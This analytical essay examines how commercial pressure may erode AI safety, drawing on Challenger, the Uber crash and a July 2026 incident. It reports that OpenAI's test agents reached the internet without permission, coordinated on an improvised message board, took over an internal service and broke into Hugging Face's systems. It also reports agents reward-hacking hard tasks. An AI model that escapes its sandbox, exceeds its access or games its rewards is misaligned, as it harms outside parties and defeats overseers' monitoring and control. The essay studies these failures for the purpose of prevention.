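This is strong evidence that a measurement replaced the goal it was meant to track, because the company responsible described how it happened. The post-mortem does not mention deadlines or rivals, so it is not evidence about either. The fault was also easy to find, since it showed up in ordinary conversations within three days. A flaw that caused one serious accident a year would probably have passed the same user test, and nobody would have noticed it that quickly.

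### How growth goals affect individual decisions

A company's stated ambitions may influence its staff even when no bonus depends on them. UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments by Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson, with more than 400 participants in all. Participants read about a firm that sold goods and advertising online and had to trade an AI system's performance against fairness or explainability. One version described the firm as "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" in its field, and another described it as "maintaining its position as a well-regarded firm".

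Participants who read about the ambitious firm were more willing to compromise on fairness and transparency. They also considered it less important for the firm's AI to avoid unfair discrimination. Those who read about the firm with a reputation to protect were more likely to delay deployment to deal with possible problems.

The researchers varied the goals themselves, so the results cannot simply reflect the kind of person who joins an ambitious company. But the business school reports only the direction of the differences, so they could be small. The choices also concerned fairness and transparency more than accidents. Kirshner and Lawson also suggest that one compromise makes the next easier to justify. This is plausible, but testing it would require a study that follows people through a series of real decisions.

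In a separate survey, reported in *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior (UPOB)*, McHugh, Duane and Aamodt gave 201 people in the United States three scenarios. In one, a start-up skips some of the testing of an AI hiring tool to meet a launch date, and the tool turns out to be biased. Participants said whether they agreed with shortening the tests, which could cause harm, and with suppressing the evidence of bias, which was certain to cause harm.

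Across the three scenarios, participants supported about 13% of the decisions in which harm was uncertain and 11% of those in which it was certain. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). The difference may also have little to do with uncertainty, because the decisions differed in other ways. For example, concealing a known fault is a different act from testing too little. The paper describes its participants as technology professionals, but the selection criteria it lists include having a job and using technology frequently, not working in the technology industry.

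In both conditions, most people rejected the dangerous choice. They had read about the deadline, the skipped tests and the possible victims on a single page, but staff in a large organisation seldom see all of this at once.

### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone choosing danger. It describes work as having three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, people lose safe control of the work.

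Inside these boundaries, people constantly try slightly different ways of doing their jobs. Managers favour the cheaper ones, and staff favour those that take less effort. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and therefore towards the third. A company notices overspending and overwork straight away, but it may not notice a loss of safety until an accident happens.

Backup defences make this drift harder to notice, because skipping one check usually has no visible effect when other layers of protection remain. Whether it is dangerous depends on what other people have skipped. Rasmussen's analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster included choices about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbours and timetable. Different people made these choices at different times, each trying to save money, and none of them could see how the choices combined. Rasmussen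 argued that, once the choices had been made, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour was enough to cause an accident, and if that one had not, another probably would have.

The same thing could happen to the time an AI developer sets aside for evaluating a new model. Suppose the developer allows 20 days, announces a launch date, and shortens the evaluation whenever training overruns. If each release shortens the period by 10%, only about seven days remain after ten releases, although no single cut was longer than two days. Meanwhile, the team that monitors models after launch might cut staff because it trusts the evaluations. The evaluators might accept shorter tests because they trust the monitoring, and each decision would look reasonable to the people who made it.

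Rasmussen based the theory partly on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. These reports cannot show how many organisations drift in the same way without having an accident. The theory also does not include a way to measure how close an organisation is to the boundary, so investigators can in hindsight attribute almost any accident to drift.

### How warnings come to seem normal

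The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, a case in which engineers recorded every step. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had a monopoly on shuttle flights in the United States, so no commercial rival was about to overtake it, but it had won approval for the shuttle by persuading Congress that the programme would essentially pay its own way. The programme's budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never achieved, and every delay widened the gap.

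Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings in flight. When they found some in 1981, they looked for the cause and thought they had fixed it, and the rings on the next flight were undamaged. Tests also suggested that a second ring would hold if the first one failed. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) describes how the engineers came to accept more and more damage, supporting each decision with more sophisticated analysis. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People reinterpret a departure from what they expected as acceptable, then judge the next departure against the new standard.

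In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why the damage did not look like a warning. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might precede one with little or none. Others were weak, because the damage happened in unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to return. Eventually the signals became routine, and the engineers took frequent damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

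The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, which seemed to support them, but a run that long would still happen about 38% of the time if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster. Those flights had also launched in warmer weather than was forecast for *Challenger*.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They had rushed to prepare their charts so the matter could be settled before the ground crew began fuelling the shuttle after midnight, and some of the data contradicted the limit they proposed. NASA managers attacked the analysis. During a break in the conference call, four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers did not know that people at the other two sites on the call agreed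 with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

Vaughan argues that the participants in the Challenger launch decision followed NASA's usual rules. She rejects the press account, in which managers knew the launch was dangerous and broke the safety rules to keep to the schedule. One of NASA's rules required numerical evidence for every recommendation. This normally made for good engineering, but on this occasion it favoured the people who wanted to launch, because the engineers had a serious worry but poor data. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when they had only a feeling to set against the results of a user test.

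Repeated alerts could come to seem normal at an AI company in the same way. Suppose a monitoring program reports that a coding agent has tried to open files outside its assigned folder. Engineers investigate and find a harmless cause. After dozens of similar reports, they stop investigating, or set the program to ignore such attempts. Their evidence for that decision comes from the current model doing its current work, and may not apply to a more capable model or to an agent with access to more important files.

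Safety staff might not correct the mistake. At NASA, a formal review before each flight brought in specialists to challenge the engineers, but the reviewers depended on the same engineers for their information. NASA's internal safety office relied on the agency for its budget and authority, lost staff to cost-cutting and could not run its own tests. Safety evaluators at an AI company would be in much the same position if they reported to the head of product and relied on the product team for computing power and test results. Even if they were honest, they could still see the risk mostly as the product team saw it.

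### Goals and rules that protect

An organisation's goals can also favour safety. The owners of deregulated American reactors, for example, lost income whenever a plant shut down unexpectedly. Goals conflict with safety most when an organisation can make progress on a target, such as user growth, while becoming less safe.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model offers two remedies. An employer can give the measurable tasks to people with strong incentives and the rest to people on fixed pay. At an AI company, this would mean a separate safety team whose pay does not depend on launches. The employer can also replace incentives with restrictions. An AI company's version would be a release gate, a rule that no model may launch until it passes certain checks. But their model assumes an employer who knows what safety is worth. Neither remedy does much if senior executives undervalue safety and can overrule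 the team or waive the rule.

Safety reviews can also fail when everyone follows the procedure. NASA's review had four levels, and about 150 people attended the last one. It still approved flights with damaged O-rings, because each level built on the analysis from the level below. OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a sycophantic model could pass them.

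After the *Challenger* accident, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority. Each NASA centre kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities they oversaw, and later budget cuts reduced their numbers again. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights too, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that the silence of safety staff had undermined oversight.

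This history is good evidence against safety offices that depend on the people they check. It is weaker evidence that independent offices work, because NASA had not set up the office that the commission recommended. The agency did have an independent outside panel, but it inspected too rarely to stop either accident.

Under the multitask model, bonuses tied to safety can reward behaviour that does not improve safety. If a bonus depends on a low number of reported incidents, staff can earn it by preventing incidents or by not reporting them, and not reporting them is usually easier. Paying for completed tests avoids this, but rewards testing whether or not it makes anything safer. The NASA and OpenAI cases provide no evidence on how such bonuses work in practice.

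Rasmussen had more confidence in making the limits of safe operation visible than in safety campaigns or new safety devices. Campaigns counter the pressure to save money only while they last, and people tend to use up any extra margin that a new device gives them. A fixed minimum period for evaluating a model would be a visible limit, because a manager who wanted to shorten it would have to say so. If the organisation promised only "thorough testing", managers could reduce the testing without breaking the promise.

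The most encouraging case is American air traffic control, which Vaughan compared with NASA. It was also short of money and worked to tight schedules, but it avoided NASA's repeated disasters. In the 1990s the government gave controllers a legal right to help design new equipment and working arrangements. They used their design experience after 2004, when a new radar centre near Boston combined staff from two facilities. The control room was so large that controllers could not hear one another, and the first trainees from the smaller facility failed to qualify on the busier airspace. Managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room together and divided the airspace differently.

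Two organisations are too few to show that this right made the difference. Controllers also handle standardised aircraft, while the shuttle was an experimental vehicle whose faults engineers discovered by flying it. A new AI model is more like the shuttle, because its developer learns about some of its faults only after people start using it.

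## AI accidents in which commercial pressure is said to have played a part

Almost every technology company works to deadlines, so a deadline before an accident proves little. To blame commercial pressure, an investigator also has to show that somebody took less care because of it, and that more care would have prevented the harm. Such evidence is public for very few AI accidents. The most complete record concerns several models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. The link can be hard to establish even after an official investigation, as it was for an earlier death on an Arizona road.

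### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

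The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. It traced all of these to a poor safety culture. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months before the crash.

The claim that Uber was in a hurry comes mainly from journalists. The New York Times reported within days of the crash that the team was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, and that its leaders wanted to give the chief executive a smooth ride when he visited in April. The board's statement of probable cause mentions no deadline. Either haste or inexperience with dangerous machinery could explain why Uber removed a crew member and had no dedicated safety manager.

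### What OpenAI's staff saw before the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so it was an accident, although it looked like a deliberate attack from outside.

OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on the same day in August. Both describe signs of trouble that staff saw more than six weeks before the break-in.

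| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests |
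| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

*The organisational timeline, from OpenAI's two accounts.*

The unauthorised internet access in May was already an incident, because the agents had broken a limit that OpenAI had set. It did the company little harm and could have served as a warning. But the people who later had to act had not seen the early signs. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who handled the next alarm, eight days later, did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. Similarly, the engineers at Morton Thiokol did not know before the *Challenger* launch that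 colleagues elsewhere shared their doubts.

The decision on 27 June matters most to the question of pressure, and OpenAI has not explained it. A critic of the company complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that its report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have wanted to finish the test on time. They may also have found the alert reassuring after tracing it to a hacking test, since agents in such a test are supposed to attack things. That would resemble how NASA's engineers came to treat damaged O-rings as expected behaviour.

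An outside review did not settle the matter. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the incident. But according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the signs in May or the decision in June.

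OpenAI also admits more fault in its summary than in its technical report. In the report, the company writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it writes that they "should have", which describes a mistake rather than a missed opportunity. It does not name a launch schedule or a competitor as a cause in either account.

### The employees who asked for more monitoring

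The evidence that deadlines mattered comes from a New York Times article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the article, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

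A longer version of the same story in Business Standard (2026) adds that, according to the employees, OpenAI introduced no further security measures. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary that The Straits Times published with the story.

The employees had identified a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI uses software to read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. At the time, it used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in which the incident happened. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

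This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Uber, because the executives reportedly gave the schedule as their reason before anything had gone wrong. But it does not show that the schedule caused the accident. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch depended on it directly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Deadlines for commercial models could still have influenced how the company monitored all its tests, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

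It is also uncertain whether the monitoring that the employees wanted would have prevented the break-in. The monitoring would have had to cover these tests and recognise the behaviour as dangerous, and staff would then have had to stop the run. If each of these three steps had an independent 70% chance of success, all three would succeed only about a third of the time. OpenAI's estimate is for its current monitoring, which its researchers improved once they knew what to look for. An alert reached staff on 27 June, but they let the test continue.

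In their reported reply, the executives mentioned a schedule but no competitor, so the reply is evidence of production pressure. OpenAI may well have set its release dates with its rivals in mind, but the emails as reported do not establish this.

### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned in early October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup stop a single human mistake from becoming a disaster. He also called for "careful, time-consuming planning"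 (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

Robinson also criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. If he is right, a company that worked this way would have accidents even if it had no deadlines.

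The usual argument for trial and error, that small failures teach lessons before large ones happen, holds only if somebody acts on the small failures. OpenAI had several small failures in May and June but did not learn enough from them to prevent the large one in July.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These statements describe what the company is doing now and do not show whether Robinson was right about the period before July.

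Robinson's job gave him a close view of how OpenAI prepared its launches. But his essay is a general judgement written after the incident, and the quoted passages do not connect any particular deadline with the decision to let the test continue. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024, made a similar complaint long before the incident, so hindsight cannot explain it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Leike was concerned more with long-term research than with the security of tests, and the company could have changed a great deal in the two years between his complaint and the incident. Still, he and Robinson, both senior safety employees,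 described the same priorities.

The dismissal of three other safety employees, which *The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October 2026, is harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information.

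In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its new Astra model and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes their individual accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruitment work and its IT department had not removed it when she asked.

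OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking up. It told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

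The dismissals happened more than two months after the break-in, so they cannot have contributed to it, but they may discourage future warnings. The three former employees say that current staff are now afraid to speak. If that is true, they may not send the next warning about monitoring. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because colleagues who do not know the reasons may assume the worst.

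### Other explanations for the July incident

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. The agents had used weaknesses, some of them previously unknown, in software that supported the tests. Organisations with plenty of time have such weaknesses too. OpenAI observes in its technical report that security gaps often come from human error, or from unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. This resembles Rasmussen's account of how separate, reasonable decisions add up to danger.

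Outside security researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws elsewhere at OpenAI, including some that exposed employees' internal messages, and that the company had at first ignored their reports. This suggests that OpenAI's security was weak in general, not only in tests before a launch. Pressure could still be the underlying cause. Some employees told the newspaper that both problems were part of a pattern of the company not prioritising security.

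Another possibility is that OpenAI took reasonable care but its models became more capable than anyone had expected. OpenAI says that its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It describes the incident as the first known case in which a group of AI agents carried out an attack without authorisation.

Surprise is a good explanation for the original design of the test environment, but a weaker one for what happened after late May, when staff had seen agents reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from it. Responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, yet the tests resumed two days later. The quick restart might reflect pressure to get results, or equally a belief that the repairs had solved the problem.

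OpenAI also found causes in the models' training. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that some agents had earned rewards after getting round the limits of a task, which taught them to do it again. The test made this worse. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The agents were pursuing a score instead of the skill it was meant to measure, much as the GPT-4o update had pursued users' approval. This explains the agents' behaviour but not the staff's decision to let them continue.

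Anthropic and Meta disclosed after the July incident that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, so OpenAI's management cannot be the only cause. But all three companies were building increasingly capable models and competing with one another, so their similar accidents could be explained either by capabilities advancing faster than forecast or by competition making developers careless.

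### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Two developers take competitors into account in their safety policies, which is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than anything published about the July incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they need before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would remain more protective than the other developer.

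OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards would prevent less of the total harm. This can be true for one company and still lead to a bad result if every company reasons this way. If each developer agrees to stay slightly more careful than its least careful competitor, then whenever that competitor lowers its standards, all the others can lower theirs to nearly the same level.

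In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a unilateral commitment to pause training if it could not put adequate safety measures in place for a more capable model. It promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

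This is close to Gan's model, in which a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. It contradicts the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. Anthropic's change of policy shows which argument its leaders found more convincing, but not which is correct.

The companies' stated reasons may not be their only ones. A developer that wanted to relax a costly rule to increase revenue would probably also prefer to blame its competitors. A change of policy is also not in itself an accident. About five months after the change, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real systems, but the timing does not show that the two are connected.

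### When OpenAI slowed down

Competitive pressure does not always stop developers from delaying their most valuable work. OpenAI has delayed such work more than once since July 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold even as smaller ones resumed. OpenAI said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

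Sabin reports that the company also delayed the release of Astra that month. According to Constantin, it shelved a planned launch of Astra around the start of October because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

When agents reached the internet without permission in May, OpenAI continued the work. In August, after the break-in, it paused training on the models it planned to release. The company was competing in the same market both times, so competition did not always produce the same response. But OpenAI had learned in the meantime how much damage such access could lead to. Also in August, it promised clearer rules on who may stop a run, and said that responders should pause any activity that triggered one of the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

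Continuing had also become riskier for OpenAI. The July break-in was public knowledge, and by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Another break-in would have damaged the company far more than the first. The pause therefore shows that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work when it is under public scrutiny. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have done the same before an accident. The shelved launch is stronger evidence of restraint, because a test result stopped a commercial release before it had harmed anyone, but regulators and journalists were watching then too.

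Rivalry can also encourage safety measures. NPR reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Altman also backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices, but companies may also copy precautions, at least when the public can see them and refusing would look careless.

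### What individual cases can prove

A well-documented case can show that pressure affected a decision, but not how often this happens or how much it adds to the risk. If nine in ten of a developer's tests were run against a deadline, about nine in ten of its accidents would involve such tests even if deadlines made no difference. To measure the effect, a researcher would also need to know about hurried tests that went well and unhurried ones that went badly, and journalists rarely write about either.

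Hindsight also distorts the record. The two employees' emails became news because the models later escaped. Staff at a large company may send many warnings, and executives cannot act on all of them. Outsiders cannot judge how unreasonable the refusal was at the time without knowing how many other concerns OpenAI's executives rejected and how many of those proved unfounded. But Leike's criticism and the emails predate the accident, so Leike and the two employees cannot have invented their concerns afterwards.

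Nearly every source also has something to gain or lose. OpenAI faces investigations and has reason to stress surprise and technical flaws over management decisions. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) promised a review overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. The dismissed employees are defending their reputations, and people who resign in protest want others to agree they were right to leave. The most reliable statements are therefore those that harm the interests of whoever made them, such as OpenAI's admission that it saw signs in May and let a test continue in June.

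OpenAI could test the effect of deadlines with its own records. Using several years of safety alerts, it could compare how often on-call staff stopped a run in the weeks before a launch with how often they did so at other times. If they stopped runs less often before launches, and the alerts were equally serious, that would be much better evidence than anyone's memory of a single night in June.

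## Why organisations withhold incident reports

OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May 2026, but the company did not describe this publicly until August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Other developers of similar agents could have used an earlier warning. However, it would have helped OpenAI's competitors most, and OpenAI would have had to answer for the incident. Organisations in many industries face the same choice about whether to report an accident or near miss.

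### Five firms with one report each

Suppose five firms each hold one report of a near miss. A firm that publishes its report loses 4 units of value through legal risk, bad press and staff time. Each of the other four firms gains 2, because it can fix the same fault before being harmed by it. Each published report therefore benefits the group, which gains 8 and loses 4. If all five firms publish, each one gains 8 from the others' reports and loses 4 by publishing its own, so it ends up 4 better off.

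But no firm gains by publishing its own report. If the other four publish, a firm that withholds its report can still read theirs, and gets 8 instead of 4. If none of the others publish, a firm gets 0 by withholding and loses 4 by publishing. Withholding is better by 4 whatever the others do, so five self-interested firms publish nothing and all get 0. Economists call this a collective action problem.

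Firms might share more incident reports if a safe harbour reduced what they lose by publishing from 4 to 1, or if they let only contributors read the pool of reports.

| Rule | Each firm, if all report | A firm that withholds while the rest report | A firm that reports alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may read, cost 4 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Anyone may read, cost 1 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Contributors only, cost 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
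| Contributors only, cost 1 | 7 | 0 | −1 |

The safe harbour alone does not make reporting the better choice, because a firm still gets 8 by withholding and 7 by reporting. But reporting now leaves the firm only 1 worse off, so a weaker motive can outweigh the loss. A firm that values its reputation with regulators at 2 would publish with the safe harbour but not without it.

Closing the pool to firms that don't contribute makes reporting worthwhile if enough others report too. At a cost of 4, a firm gains by joining only if at least three others contribute, and it breaks even with two. The pool may therefore never get started. If there is also a safe harbour, one other contributor is enough. A closed pool also excludes researchers, the public and any firm that has had no incidents to report, and a firm could gain access by submitting a trivial report.

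Firms that deal with one another for years have a further reason to share incident reports. Suppose that when one firm withholds a report, the others stop publishing for good. The firm that withheld gains 4 once and then loses 4 in every later round, so it does at least as well by publishing if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. The threat works only if the others notice the withholding, and they can't tell a firm that is hiding a near miss from one that had none.

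### Lawsuits that can obtain internal records

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to add their own records. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that, after eight years, this has not happened in the way he hoped. He mainly blames tort law, under which people can sue for harm. A plaintiff has to prove a harm, and an incident report documents one. Through discovery, each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, so an honest engineering account of what went wrong could become the plaintiff's best evidence.

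McGregor thinks the legal risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar cases were pending. Courts had begun to treat software as a product that can be defective.

Under American rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. But several appeals courts have ruled that this protection does not cover the company's own investigation of the accident. Writing down why a fault happened is therefore legally riskier for a company than fixing it, even though other companies need that explanation.

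Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which record a fault without describing it as a harm. He recommends that they also gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because they already have channels for reporting security flaws and would meet less political resistance.

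The advice to companies would help each company learn from its own mistakes, but the other four firms in the example would still receive no information about them. It could even make sharing harder, because American law protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and a company usually gives up that protection if it passes them to a competitor. The advice to governments would cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in but not the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

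McGregor bases his account on many conversations, and he wants companies' data for a project he runs. His account is good evidence that companies worry about liability, but not of how much more they would report without that worry.

### Reputation, secrets and regulators

The first company to publish a fault attracts attention that its silent competitors avoid, even those with the same fault. A well-known argument holds that silence should hurt a company too. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers know a seller has information about quality, they will take silence as a bad sign. The seller with the highest quality then discloses it to stand apart from the rest, the second highest follows, and eventually only the lowest stays silent.

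That reasoning fails if buyers don't know whether the seller has anything to disclose. Car buyers can ask for crash-test results because they know manufacturers run the tests. Customers of an AI company don't know whether one of its agents nearly escaped last week, so they learn little from its silence. Companies therefore have much more reputational incentive to publish test results that customers expect than near misses that nobody has heard of.

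Reports can also reveal secrets. To explain how an agent got out of a test, a developer may have to describe what an unreleased model can do, how the company trained it and where the monitoring failed. Competitors could use the information about capabilities and training, and attackers could use the information about monitoring. The developer could leave these details out, but then others would learn less from the report. Aviation's confidentiality rules hide a reporter among thousands of pilots, but so few developers work on the most advanced AI models that competitors could often guess which one had written an anonymous report.

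A report may also attract regulators. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), AI companies had in recent months disclosed cases of agents hacking outside websites. The FTC did not say that these disclosures had prompted the investigation, which had reportedly been going on for months. Companies may still infer a link when deciding whether to publish another incident.

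### Competition law in the United States

Companies that share information with rivals also have to consider competition law, especially when they share commercial data. The US Justice Department recently settled a case against Agri Stats, an information exchange for meat processors. According to the American Action Forum, the department alleged that Agri Stats circulated sensitive data that helped producers raise prices and cut output. An incident report need not contain prices or production plans, and American courts usually judge information exchanges by their actual effect on competition.

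Companies take a bigger legal risk if they also agree on a response. If three developers learned of a common fault and promised one another to hold back their models until they had fixed it, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit supply, which can be illegal whatever its effects. Arguing that the agreement protects safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous structures.

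Uncertainty about antitrust law can stop even lawful exchanges between organisations. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' fear of antitrust law as a central reason for not working together more. A researcher with an urgent finding may not have time for a legal review, and an official opinion from the antitrust agencies often takes months. The article's two writers have a stake in the argument, because their institute advised on a bill to change the law.

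Antitrust concerns can discourage companies from sharing safety information. One example is information about distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model to copy its abilities. American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps its members share safety information. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing even how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Citing Bloomberg, the International Center for Law & Economics reports that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, but were still unsure what they could lawfully share.

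Distillation harms all of these companies without embarrassing any of them, so it should be one of the easiest subjects for them to discuss. If the law makes them hesitate to discuss even that, it could easily deter them from discussing their own accidents. However, the testimony came from the head of an industry body, and companies that would rather not share have a strong incentive to blame the law.

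In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). By early August they had issued no guidance on AI security.

In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about listed AI security risks in good faith and for no other significant purpose. They could also agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department in writing. A company sued by a rival or customer would have to prove that it met these conditions, and exchanges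 of price or cost information would not be exempt.

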